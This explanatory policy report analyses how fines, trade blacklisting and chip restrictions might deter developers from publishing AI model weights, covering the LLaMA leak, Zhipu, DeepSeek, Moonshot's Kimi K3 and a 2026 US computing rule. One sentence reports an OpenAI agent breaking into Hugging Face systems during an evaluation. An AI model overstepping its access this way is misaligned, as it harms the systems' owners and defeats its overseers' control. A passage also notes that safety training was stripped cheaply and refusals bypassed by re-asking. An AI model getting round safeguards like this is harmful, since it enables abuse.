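# Penalties for releasing AI model weights that cannot be recalled

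## Why published weights cannot be recalled and what a penalty must do

An AI language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine what the model produces from an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves. A developer can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model through a website or programming interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI have all done both.

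"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most so-called open-source models come without their training data or training software. This hardly matters for control, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

Governments, companies, industry bodies and courts can penalize a developer for an open-weight release in several ways, from fines and lawsuits to cutting off its computing power. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do almost nothing about the copies, so anyone who wants to prevent a release must either block it in advance or make the developer expect a penalty large enough to deter it.

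People disagree about how often a release of weights is worth stopping. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists benefits of open weights: users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai, hold that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, accept open weights for less capable models and oppose them at the frontier. A penalty works the same way whichever releases it is meant to stop.

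### What a developer gives up

A developer's control over a hosted model depends entirely on the fact that every request passes through its machines. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists the main powers this gives the developer: monitoring how people use the model, updating its safety filters, revoking a user's access, and shutting the system down. Toh and Jain add limiting request rates and investigating abuse. If someone finds a way to extract dangerous instructions, the developer can see the pattern in its logs and close the accounts involved. It can then correct the model for every user, perhaps within a day, because they all use the same version.

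A downloaded copy runs on someone else's machine, where the developer cannot update, monitor or recall it. The developer can publish a corrected model, but only some users will choose to install it. It can also watch for patterns of abuse on its own hosted service and guess that similar abuse is happening elsewhere. Tse and colleagues recommend this, but acknowledge that it leaves most of the gap in monitoring.

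One safeguard, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, stays with the weights after release, but it is weak. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Once one competent team has removed a model's safety training and uploaded the result, anyone else can use it without knowing how to do the same.

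Waiting to publish a hosted model's weights keeps both options open, because the developer can publish them at any later date, but nobody can close the model once they are published.

### The LLaMA leak

The clearest example is an early one, Meta's LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. When Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023, it tried to be careful, offering the weights only to researchers, case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that copies were soon circulating as several torrents, and that someone had filed a request on Meta's own GitHub page to add the link.

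A torrent is a file that people share over BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads the file also passes pieces of it on to others. BitTorrent has no central server, so Meta had nobody it could ask to take the file down.

Meta sent takedown requests to the hosts it could find. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported the requests within days of the leak, along with a statement in which Meta did not deny the leak and defended its approach to sharing models. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, complied. On 20 March, Meta's agent sent GitHub, the largest host of software code, a demand under US copyright law, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). It targeted llama-dl, a small program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Because the agent stated that most copies of the program also infringed, GitHub applied the notice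 to all 403 repositories in the program's family.

The hosts obeyed the notices, but removing 403 copies of a download program left the weights themselves online. Meta's legal claim was also weak. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns claimants that copyright generally does not cover facts, including data, and it is far from obvious that it covers a list of numbers produced by a training run. A user who contests a notice gets the material back within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court, so Meta would have had to litigate that question against anyone who persisted. Meanwhile 17 days had passed, during which a programmer had released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers.

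Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted by CyberScoop, thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position because its model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Takedown notices make this problem worse, since they mostly inconvenience people who comply with them.

Even a developer that changes its mind within hours can be too late to recall its weights. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* found that several people had downloaded it in those hours and put it back online. Deleting the model did not remove those copies, even though Microsoft was the publisher and had every legal right to withdraw it.

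In 2024 the US Commerce Department asked the public whether anyone could regain control of model weights that had already spread. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) answered that there is likely no way to do so without methods built in before release. It pointed to research on models that run only on particular chips and on models that resist further training for specified tasks. Licence terms do not provide that control either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

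After the LLaMA weights leaked, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two leading members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023 that Meta should have foreseen the spread. Their letter asked the company a long list of questions but threatened no penalty. Six weeks later Meta deliberately published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, with many commercial uses allowed.

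### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

LLaMA was a modest system by today's standards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year. The lag is somewhat longer in hacking skills. The October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. That model has turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about 1,000 dollars each.

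These lags limit what a penalty can achieve. Holding back one model usually delays a capability only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, and a few more months of it may be quite valuable, but a penalty that stops only one developer will not achieve much more than that.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a developer with a finished model is deciding whether to publish the weights. Its best alternative may be to sell access to a hosted version, publish a weaker model, or wait. Let *G* be how much more the developer gains from publishing than from that alternative, before any penalty. If *G* is negative, the developer will keep the weights private even without the threat of a penalty.

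A sanction would cost the developer *S*, and *p* is the chance that somebody imposes it. The loss usually comes later than the gain, and a developer cares less about a dollar lost in two years than a dollar earned now, so it scales the loss down by a factor *d* between 0 and 1. At the time of the decision, the expected cost of the sanction is *p* × *d* × *S*.

Publishing also changes the developer's standing with customers, recruits and officials, whether or not anyone imposes a formal sanction. Let *L* be the net loss of reputation. It is negative when the release wins more admirers than it loses. The value of publishing is then *G* − (*p* × *d* × *S*) − *L*, and the developer holds back when this falls below zero:

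*p* × *d* × *S* + *L* > *G*

The relevant *p* is the developer's own estimate, on the day it decides, of how much publishing raises the chance of a sanction. A developer that expects a trade ban with probability 0.6 if it publishes and 0.5 if it does not has a *p* of only 0.1. Because the estimate is made in advance, a sanction that nobody has announced or used before may have no deterrent effect, however severe it later turns out to be. If the penalty is money, *S* is limited to what the sanctioner can actually collect, which may be far less than the nominal penalty when the developer has few assets.

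An invented example gives a feeling for the sizes. Let *G* be 400 million dollars and *L* zero.

| Sanction | *S* (million dollars) | *p* | *d* | *p* × *d* × *S* | Deters at *G* = 400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, certain and immediate | 15 | 1 | 1 | 15 | No |
| Loss of computing power, unlikely | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 160 | No |
| Loss of computing power, likely | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 480 | Yes |
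| The same, after three years | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.51 | about 307 | No |

Even if the developer were certain to be fined, the fine would have to be about 27 times as large to deter it. The loss of computing power is a large enough penalty, but with *d* at 0.8 it deters the developer only if the developer puts the chance of incurring it above one half. A value of 0.8 fits a one-year delay for a company that discounts the future at 25 per cent a year, which is plausible for a young firm in a fast-moving market. If the delay grew to three years, as it easily could in a contested legal case, the same sanction at the same probability would no longer be enough.

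Reputation can raise or lower the threshold. The probability must exceed 0.375 if publishing would cost the developer 100 million dollars' worth of goodwill, and 0.625 if publishing would earn it that much.

### Why the threat is hard to believe

The core of this calculation comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which treated a would-be offender as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Halving the chance while doubling the severity does not change the deterrent for an offender who is indifferent to risk, like the developer above. The chance matters more than the severity to an offender who enjoys risk, as founders of AI companies may well do.

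In ordinary crime, *p* depends largely on the chance of getting caught, and police do not find most burglars. A developer releasing open weights, by contrast, wants adoption, so it announces the model, puts its name on it and uploads it to a public site. Except for leaks, detection is almost certain, so *p* depends on whether anybody will punish the release.

Becker's model barely addresses this, since it treats enforcement as something the state simply chooses. Thomas Schelling, who wrote about threats between nuclear powers, analyzed a threat as a commitment to do something one would rather not do when the time comes. Once the weights are out, punishing the developer harms the punisher. A government that cuts off chip sales takes revenue from its own chip makers, and a cloud company that drops a customer loses the fees. The punishment also recovers nothing, because the copies stay where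 they are. A punisher who considers only this release will therefore let it pass. The developer can work this out beforehand, so it estimates *p* as near zero and publishes.

There are two possible solutions to this problem. The first depends on later releases. If punishing this developer will hold back its next model, or deter other developers who are watching, the punisher may gain more than it loses. AI developers nearly always have a next model. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.1 in April and GLM-5.2 in June, and GLM-5.3 had followed by October. But each time a government condemns a release and then tolerates it, every developer learns to expect a lower *p*.

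The other solution is to make the penalty automatic, so that nobody has to decide on it after the release. A statute can fix a sanction and leave officials no discretion, or a supply contract can provide that it ends if the customer publishes a certain kind of model. Schelling argued that giving up one's freedom of choice can be a source of strength, because the other side can no longer hope for a change of mind. However, an automatic penalty also applies in cases where a sensible official would have waived it.

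Schelling also saw that a threat must come with a believable promise to spare the target if it holds back. A government that would like to weaken a foreign competitor anyway can easily convince the competitor that it will strike, but will have great difficulty convincing it that restraint will be rewarded. If the competitor doubts that holding back will spare it, the extra probability *p* shrinks and it has little reason to hold back.

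### Deterrence and incapacitation

Such a government may not mind, because a sanction can also work when developers don't expect it. A developer without chips cannot train its next model, whatever it thinks about publishing weights. This effect is called incapacitation, and like deterrence, it cannot bring back weights that are already public. It succeeds when the developer's later models are delayed, weaker or never released, whereas deterrence succeeds when a developer that could have published chooses not to, so the sanction is never used.

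A threat to cut off computing power works only while the developer still has some to lose. A government that imposes the full cutoff now, to slow the developer down, can therefore no longer use that threat to deter the next release. It could offer to restore access in return for restraint, which would make the sanction conditional again, provided the developer believes the offer.

### Who is releasing

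How much any of this matters depends on who holds the weights.

A large commercial firm publishes for strategic reasons. The two senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. In 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, saw Meta as occupying an "open access" niche to set itself apart. *G* may be a large sum, but the firm also has offices, customers, bank accounts and government contracts that many authorities can reach. *S* can be very large, and the firm has lawyers to estimate it.

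For a start-up, *G* can be most of what the company is worth. Three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights within days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that other companies can then run the model on their own machines, so it spreads far beyond what its maker could serve. A fine has limited force against such a company because there may be little to collect, but losing chips or cloud access could put it out of business. However, taking away computing power also makes hosting harder, and hosting is usually a start-up's best alternative to publishing. Because *G* measures publishing against that alternative, the sanction makes publishing the next model more attractive by comparison.

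When a state backs a laboratory, the state receives part of *G*, as prestige or through foreign users who come to depend on the country's technology. The state can also absorb part of *S* by replacing lost revenue with a subsidy, and a foreign court may be unable to seize the laboratory's assets. Foreign sanctioners can then only restrict what the laboratory must buy abroad. The laboratory's own government is in a far stronger position to penalize it.

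Some groups publish weights out of conviction. MIRI mentions developers who think it is important that everyone has access to the weights of widely used models, and Özcan and colleagues found that one maker of the ten most downloaded text models was a company whose stated mission was to open the most advanced models to everyone. Money is a poor measure of *G* for such groups. *L* may well be negative, since punishment by a government can raise a group's standing among the people whose opinion it values. Threats that would stop a company may not deter such a group, in which case a sanction can only incapacitate it.

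Among releasers, Becker's original account applies only to the leaker. Whoever posted the LLaMA link used an anonymous board, so *p* is limited mainly by the chance of identification, which is close to one for every other releaser. *S* can be severe for an individual with a career and a clean record, and *G* may be no more than amusement or satisfying a grievance. A penalty on the company that let the weights leak would instead affect its security spending, rather than any decision to publish. The same holds for accidents like WizardLM 2, where the researchers who uploaded the model had not knowingly broken a rule.

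## The US trade blacklist and the release of Kimi K3

Anyone supplying US goods or technology to a foreign organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence. US officials have used the list, or considered using it, against three Chinese developers of open-weight models. They added Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025. During 2025 they also approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held the listing back. In July 2026 they raised the possibility of listing Moonshot AI, days before it published the weights of Kimi K3. Officials did not give the publishing of weights as the offence in any of these cases, so the cases provide limited evidence about deterrence.

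### How a listing works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under the rule that added Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025), the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to prove that anyone broke a law. The government does not have to give notice or invite comment, and the Zhipu rule took effect the day it was published, though some goods already on their way to port had about a month to leave without a licence. A listing therefore avoids the long delay that weakens a court case as a deterrent.

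The committee adds a name to the list by majority vote but removes one only if every member agrees. A company that hopes to get off the list by behaving better therefore needs to satisfy all four or five departments on the committee.

Once a company is on the list, suppliers need a licence to send it anything subject to the US export regulations. The regulations cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain or depend on them. For Zhipu, as for many other listed companies, officials review applications under a "presumption of denial", so a supplier should expect a refusal.

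The restrictions apply to what a listed company buys and do not stop Americans from using its products. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, the American model library, during an evaluation. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its response, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Zhipu had been on the list for 18 months by then.

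How much a listing hurts a company depends on what it needs to buy. Huawei, which the US listed in 2019, made phones and network equipment with many foreign components. After the US extended the restrictions in 2020 to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, Huawei's revenue fell by nearly 29 per cent in a year. A language-model company assembles no comparable product and mainly needs staff, data and computing power. Publicly available software, including most of the standard tools for training models, is largely outside the regulations.

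That leaves computing power as the main thing a model developer can lose. However, the US already required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to any company in China, listed or not. A listing also makes it hard for the company to buy servers, less advanced chips and commercial software. Until November 2026, a listing did little to stop a company from renting chips in data centres abroad. The additional loss from a listing is the *S* that matters for deterrence, and for a Chinese model developer it may be much smaller than the word "blacklist" suggests.

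Treasury sanctions are separate from the trade blacklist and can be much harsher. In their strongest form, they freeze the target's property within US reach and forbid Americans to do business with it. Banks in other countries usually stay away too, for fear of losing access to dollars. US officials mentioned both measures in the Kimi K3 affair, so a company estimating *S* would have had to guess which one they meant.

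### Zhipu after its listing

The January 2025 rule added ten companies in the Zhipu group to the blacklist on the stated grounds that they advance China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The rule gave no examples and did not mention open weights, although Zhipu had published the weights of its GLM-130B model in 2022.

The rule that added Zhipu to the list also removed three Indian nuclear organisations to help cooperation with India. On the day it appeared, Alan Estevez, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, described the additions and removals together as evidence that the list can "shape behavior". But a company can only adjust its behaviour if it knows what would get it off the list. Advanced AI research is Zhipu's entire business, and the rule did not identify any part of it that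 the company could give up. The listing was badly designed as a way of changing Zhipu's conduct, though it makes more sense as an attempt at incapacitation.

Zhipu objected that the decision had no factual basis. Its statement, reproduced in the newsletter Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, added that the listing would "not materially affect our business" because the company had its own core technology. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), however, predicted harm to business confidence and to the company's work with foreign partners. The published entries cite only the ordinary licence requirement, although Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu had received a tougher designation, like Huawei's, which extends the restrictions to more foreign-made products.

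Zhipu's releases did not slow down, and its policy became more open. In 2024 it had kept its best model, GLM-4-Plus, on its own servers. In July 2025, six months after the listing, it published the weights of its new flagship, GLM-4.5. GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 followed later that year, and the GLM-5 series in 2026. The listing probably did not cause this change. DeepSeek published its R1 model four days after the Zhipu rule took effect, and R1's success persuaded much of the Chinese industry to publish weights that year. Still, if the listing had made Zhipu noticeably more cautious about publishing, there should be some sign of it in this record.

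Zhipu's finances are harder to interpret. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reported revenue of 954 million yuan for the first half of 2026, about five times that of a year earlier. The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* put the revenue at 142 million dollars. The company lost 2.07 billion yuan, more than twice its revenue, though the loss had shrunk by 12 per cent. Hosted models and related services made up 86.5 per cent of revenue, so Zhipu could still charge people to use its models after giving the weights away. By August its annual recurring revenue, which scales current sales up to a full year, had reached 1.6 billion dollars.

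Investors were not put off either. Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at 116.20 Hong Kong dollars. They reached 2,980 in June and had fallen to 740 by 17 September, as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) reported. That was still more than six times the opening price, and the company was raising about 5 billion dollars from new shares and convertible bonds.

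Zhipu might still have grown faster without the listing. Li (2026) reported in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* that a shortage of computing power had held the company back earlier in the year. It is hard to attribute that shortage to the listing, though, because Moonshot, which was not on the list, ran so short in July that it stopped taking new subscribers. Both companies faced the general controls on chips. The financing seems to have relieved Zhipu's shortage at least partly, since the company raised its year-end revenue target by a quarter afterward.

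Zhipu's clearest setback, which had other causes, was the delay of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters planned for November 2026. Sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They expected the new limits on overseas computing power to cause further delay. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

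Now that Zhipu is on the list, officials can no longer deter it by threatening to add it. Each further release brings Zhipu no additional penalty under the list, unless officials adopt a harsher measure.

### The stalled listing of DeepSeek

In 2025 the interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the US trade blacklist. A senior State Department official also accused DeepSeek that year of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. A listing normally follows soon after the committee's vote, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters report of 17 June 2026 relayed in Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

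The companies stayed off the list ahead of President Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the delay "a positive signal" for relations between the two countries, if the report was true.

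Washington had good reason to expect retaliation. On 22 June, five days after the report, China's commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American organisations. According to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), this was a response to the US expanding a separate list of companies that Washington links to China's military. The ten included defence manufacturers such as Oshkosh Defense, as well as MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies the US needs to depend less on Chinese rare earths.

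This is a concrete case of Schelling's problem with threats. The committee judged that the companies met the standard for a listing, and the White House then considered how carrying it out would hurt the United States. A majority vote in a committee does not bind the President. It also matters that the delay became public, because other Chinese developers could otherwise have supposed that the government had not got round to DeepSeek. After 17 June they knew that it had reached a decision and then backed off.

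### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) described the model as matching OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced models. American businesses were already turning to Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and good enough for most work, which threatened American developers' income.

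On 20 July the news site Axios reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models. Officials soon distanced themselves from the report. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for signs that their makers had stolen American intellectual property, and could impose sanctions if it found theft. He also said that the administration supported open-source models.

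On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, made two allegations against Moonshot (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Bessent said that the government would consider sanctions and Entity List designations. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the government was investigating both allegations.

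Moonshot published K3's weights on Monday 27 July. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, described K3 as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot also published tools to make the model run more efficiently, but did not disclose which chips it had trained K3 on. Alibaba's cloud division announced that K3 could run on its own chips, and a computing platform built on Huawei's Ascend 910C was also ready to run it, so Chinese users could run the model without Nvidia hardware.

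From then on, nothing the US did to Moonshot could remove K3 from circulation. Even a total American ban would have applied only to people in the United States. On 28 July, CNews' *Китай пригрозил ответными мерами за угрозы США против его ИИ* (2026) reported that China had accused the United States of "hegemonism" in AI and threatened countermeasures if the US imposed sanctions.

As of early December 2026, there was no public report that Moonshot had been added to the list. In November, the Commerce Department did add seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but these were possible suppliers of computing power rather than model developers. The department cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, though it did not allege that any diversion had taken place. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names all seven, and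 neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is among them. Most of the seven are, or appear to be, parts of one business, Megaspeed.

Moonshot, meanwhile, carried on. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, was among the strongest open models by the start of December.

### Why the threat did not stop the release

The most obvious explanation is that the threat was about distillation and the use of banned chips, which Bessent and Kratsios had objected to, and not about publishing. If Moonshot had done either, it had done so before 16 July, and keeping the weights private on 27 July would not have undone it. Bessent's remark in favour of open-source models also supports this explanation. A company that took these statements at face value would have concluded that publishing would barely change its chances of being sanctioned.

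Moonshot might even have concluded that publishing K3's weights would make sanctions less likely. While K3 ran only on Moonshot's own service, sanctions on the company could have kept many Americans from using the model. After publication they could get it elsewhere, so the government had less to gain from punishing Moonshot, and American companies that had built products on K3 would have had a reason to lobby against restrictions. But publication also embarrassed Washington further, and Axios's report suggests that some officials saw open Chinese models as a problem in themselves. It is not clear which effect was larger.

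Another explanation is that Moonshot did not believe the threat. It had been publicly known for five weeks that the Trump administration was holding back a DeepSeek listing that its own committee had approved, and Bessent had spoken only of what the government was able to do. The Zhipu listing is weak evidence against this explanation, because the Biden administration made it in its last week in office. The Trump administration's March 2025 listing of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that publishes open models, is stronger evidence, though the administration had less to lose in its talks with China at the time.

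These two explanations are easy to confuse because they lead to the same decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moonshot thought the government was determined to punish distillation, and put the chance of a sanction at 60 per cent if it published and 58 per cent if it did not. The extra risk from publishing, *p*, is then 0.02. If Moonshot instead thought the government probably wouldn't carry out its threat, and put the chances at 3 and 1 per cent, *p* is still 0.02. With a loss of 2 billion dollars and *d* at 0.8, the expected cost of publishing is 32 million dollars in both cases. Leaving reputation aside, Moonshot should publish if it gains more than that.

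A third possibility is that the gain from releasing the weights outweighed any penalty Moonshot expected. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3, so its best alternative to publishing was unusually poor. It had also already promised the weights, and backing out under American pressure would have lost it respect among developers and probably in China. Blacklisting may also have looked like a minor penalty, since Moonshot could see that Zhipu had gone public while on the list and that its shares had reached more than 25 times their opening price by late June. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, wrote that sanctions on Chinese model makers would be the first to target them directly. It had forgotten Zhipu's blacklisting within 18 months, which suggests that the blacklisting made little impression as a warning.

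That argument is weakest on Treasury sanctions, which could have hurt Moonshot far more than the Entity List hurt Zhipu. Moonshot could not have judged that risk from Zhipu's experience.

The best evidence would be what Moonshot's managers, lawyers and investors wrote to each other between 21 and 27 July. Without those messages, the company's preparations could help show whether it expected a sanction whatever it did or thought officials were bluffing. If it expected a sanction, it would stock up on hardware, move its rented computing power and warn its lenders, even as it published. K3's readiness for Alibaba and Huawei chips is weak evidence of such preparation, because the general chip controls already gave every Chinese developer a reason to support those chips.

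Later events could also help distinguish between the explanations. If the administration finally listed DeepSeek, threats against other developers would become more believable without changing what those developers gain from publishing. If they then started withholding weights, disbelief was probably an important reason for their behavior in July. If they kept publishing, either the gain is too large or they still see no connection between publishing and punishment. Officials could help settle which by offering to drop a threatened sanction if a developer hosted its next model without releasing the weights. A developer that believed the offer and published anyway would show that it valued the gain more than avoiding the penalty.

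Comparing developers with different exposure to these threats would also help. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, published its LongCat-2.0 model in June 2026 and said it had trained the model on Chinese chips. Accusations about Nvidia hardware should worry Meituan less than they worry Moonshot. If companies like Meituan publish no more readily than companies under investigation, threats about chips and distillation probably have little effect on release decisions.

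From what is known so far, the mismatch between the threat and the release seems the strongest explanation, because it follows from what the officials said and does not require guessing about Moonshot's private beliefs or finances. It also means that the episode is poor evidence that threats against publication fail, since nobody clearly made such a threat.

### What research on sanctions between states adds

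Three companies are too few to calculate a success rate. Political scientists and economists have data on many more cases of sanctions between states, and they have argued for decades about how often those sanctions work.

The standard collection of sanctions cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its second edition covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this measure 40 cases succeeded, or about 35 per cent. The success rate was nearly the same in the third edition, which was published in 2007 and covered 204 cases. Sanctions with modest goals succeeded about half the time.

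In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, just over 4 per cent of the 115 cases. Pape argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, the target had never made the concession in eight, six were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape was counting sanctions as successful only when they worked alone, although governments generally use them alongside other kinds of pressure. Much of the dispute is about this definition of success, which also matters in cases involving AI developers. If Moonshot had withheld K3 after American sanctions threats and a private request from Beijing, Pape would have been reluctant to credit the sanctions.

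Both counts also suffer from a selection effect. A target that would rather give in than be sanctioned has good reason to do so when threatened, before any sanction is imposed. Imposed sanctions therefore fall disproportionately on targets that had already decided to hold out. Daniel Drezner tested this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) and found that a significant number of disputes ended at the threat stage, often with larger concessions than imposed sanctions produced. Success rates that leave out these disputes make sanctions look weaker than they are.

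The selection effect is stronger for open weights. A state under sanctions can still withdraw its troops or release its prisoners, so an imposed sanction has some chance of achieving its aim. A penalty for publishing a particular model can only affect later releases. Neither 35 per cent nor 4 per cent is a sensible estimate of how often threats would prevent releases, because both figures are based mostly on sanctions that governments went on to impose.

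Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), gives a reason to be pessimistic in the Chinese case. Countries that expect further conflict with each other are quick to use sanctions, but the target is reluctant to concede because conceding would weaken it in the next dispute and invite more demands. Allies threaten each other less often but win larger concessions when they do. A Chinese developer that withheld a model because of an American threat would set a precedent its own government would dislike, and China's response in July shows that it regards pressure on Moonshot as a matter between states. American officials might have more success with a developer in Europe, Canada or the United States.

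Identifying the threats that worked would require a list of models that developers finished but withheld for fear of a penalty. Developers seldom explain why they did not release a model, and one that had given in to a foreign government would be especially unlikely to say so.

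## The November 2026 US rule on overseas computing power

On 19 November 2026, less than four months after Moonshot published Kimi K3, the US Commerce Department put into force a rule that restricts Chinese developers' use of American AI chips in data centres outside China. The rule could hurt these developers far more than being placed on the Entity List. The Treasury, whose secretary had threatened them with sanctions in July, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It applies equally to companies that publish their weights and those that keep them private.

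### How Chinese laboratories came to rent American chips

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese developer therefore could not easily build its own Nvidia data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent computing power from someone else's. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that US controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026.

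In a typical arrangement, a company in Singapore or Malaysia buys the chips and installs them locally. Engineers in Beijing send it code and training data over the internet and download the finished weights. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reports that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba this way at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

American politicians had wanted to close this gap for some time. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

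### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two separate licence requirements, which some early news reports treated as one. The first concerns data centres anywhere in the world that supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The second concerns shipments of advanced chips to five countries where officials see a high risk of smuggling. This second requirement applies whether or not Chinese companies will use the chips, but exempts recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the US.

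| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| New chips for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, if they know of this use |
| Chips already abroad, in a data centre that later starts supplying Chinese companies on this scale | The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer |
| A data centre that was already supplying them before the rule | The data centre, within 90 days |
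| Any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The supplier, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US |

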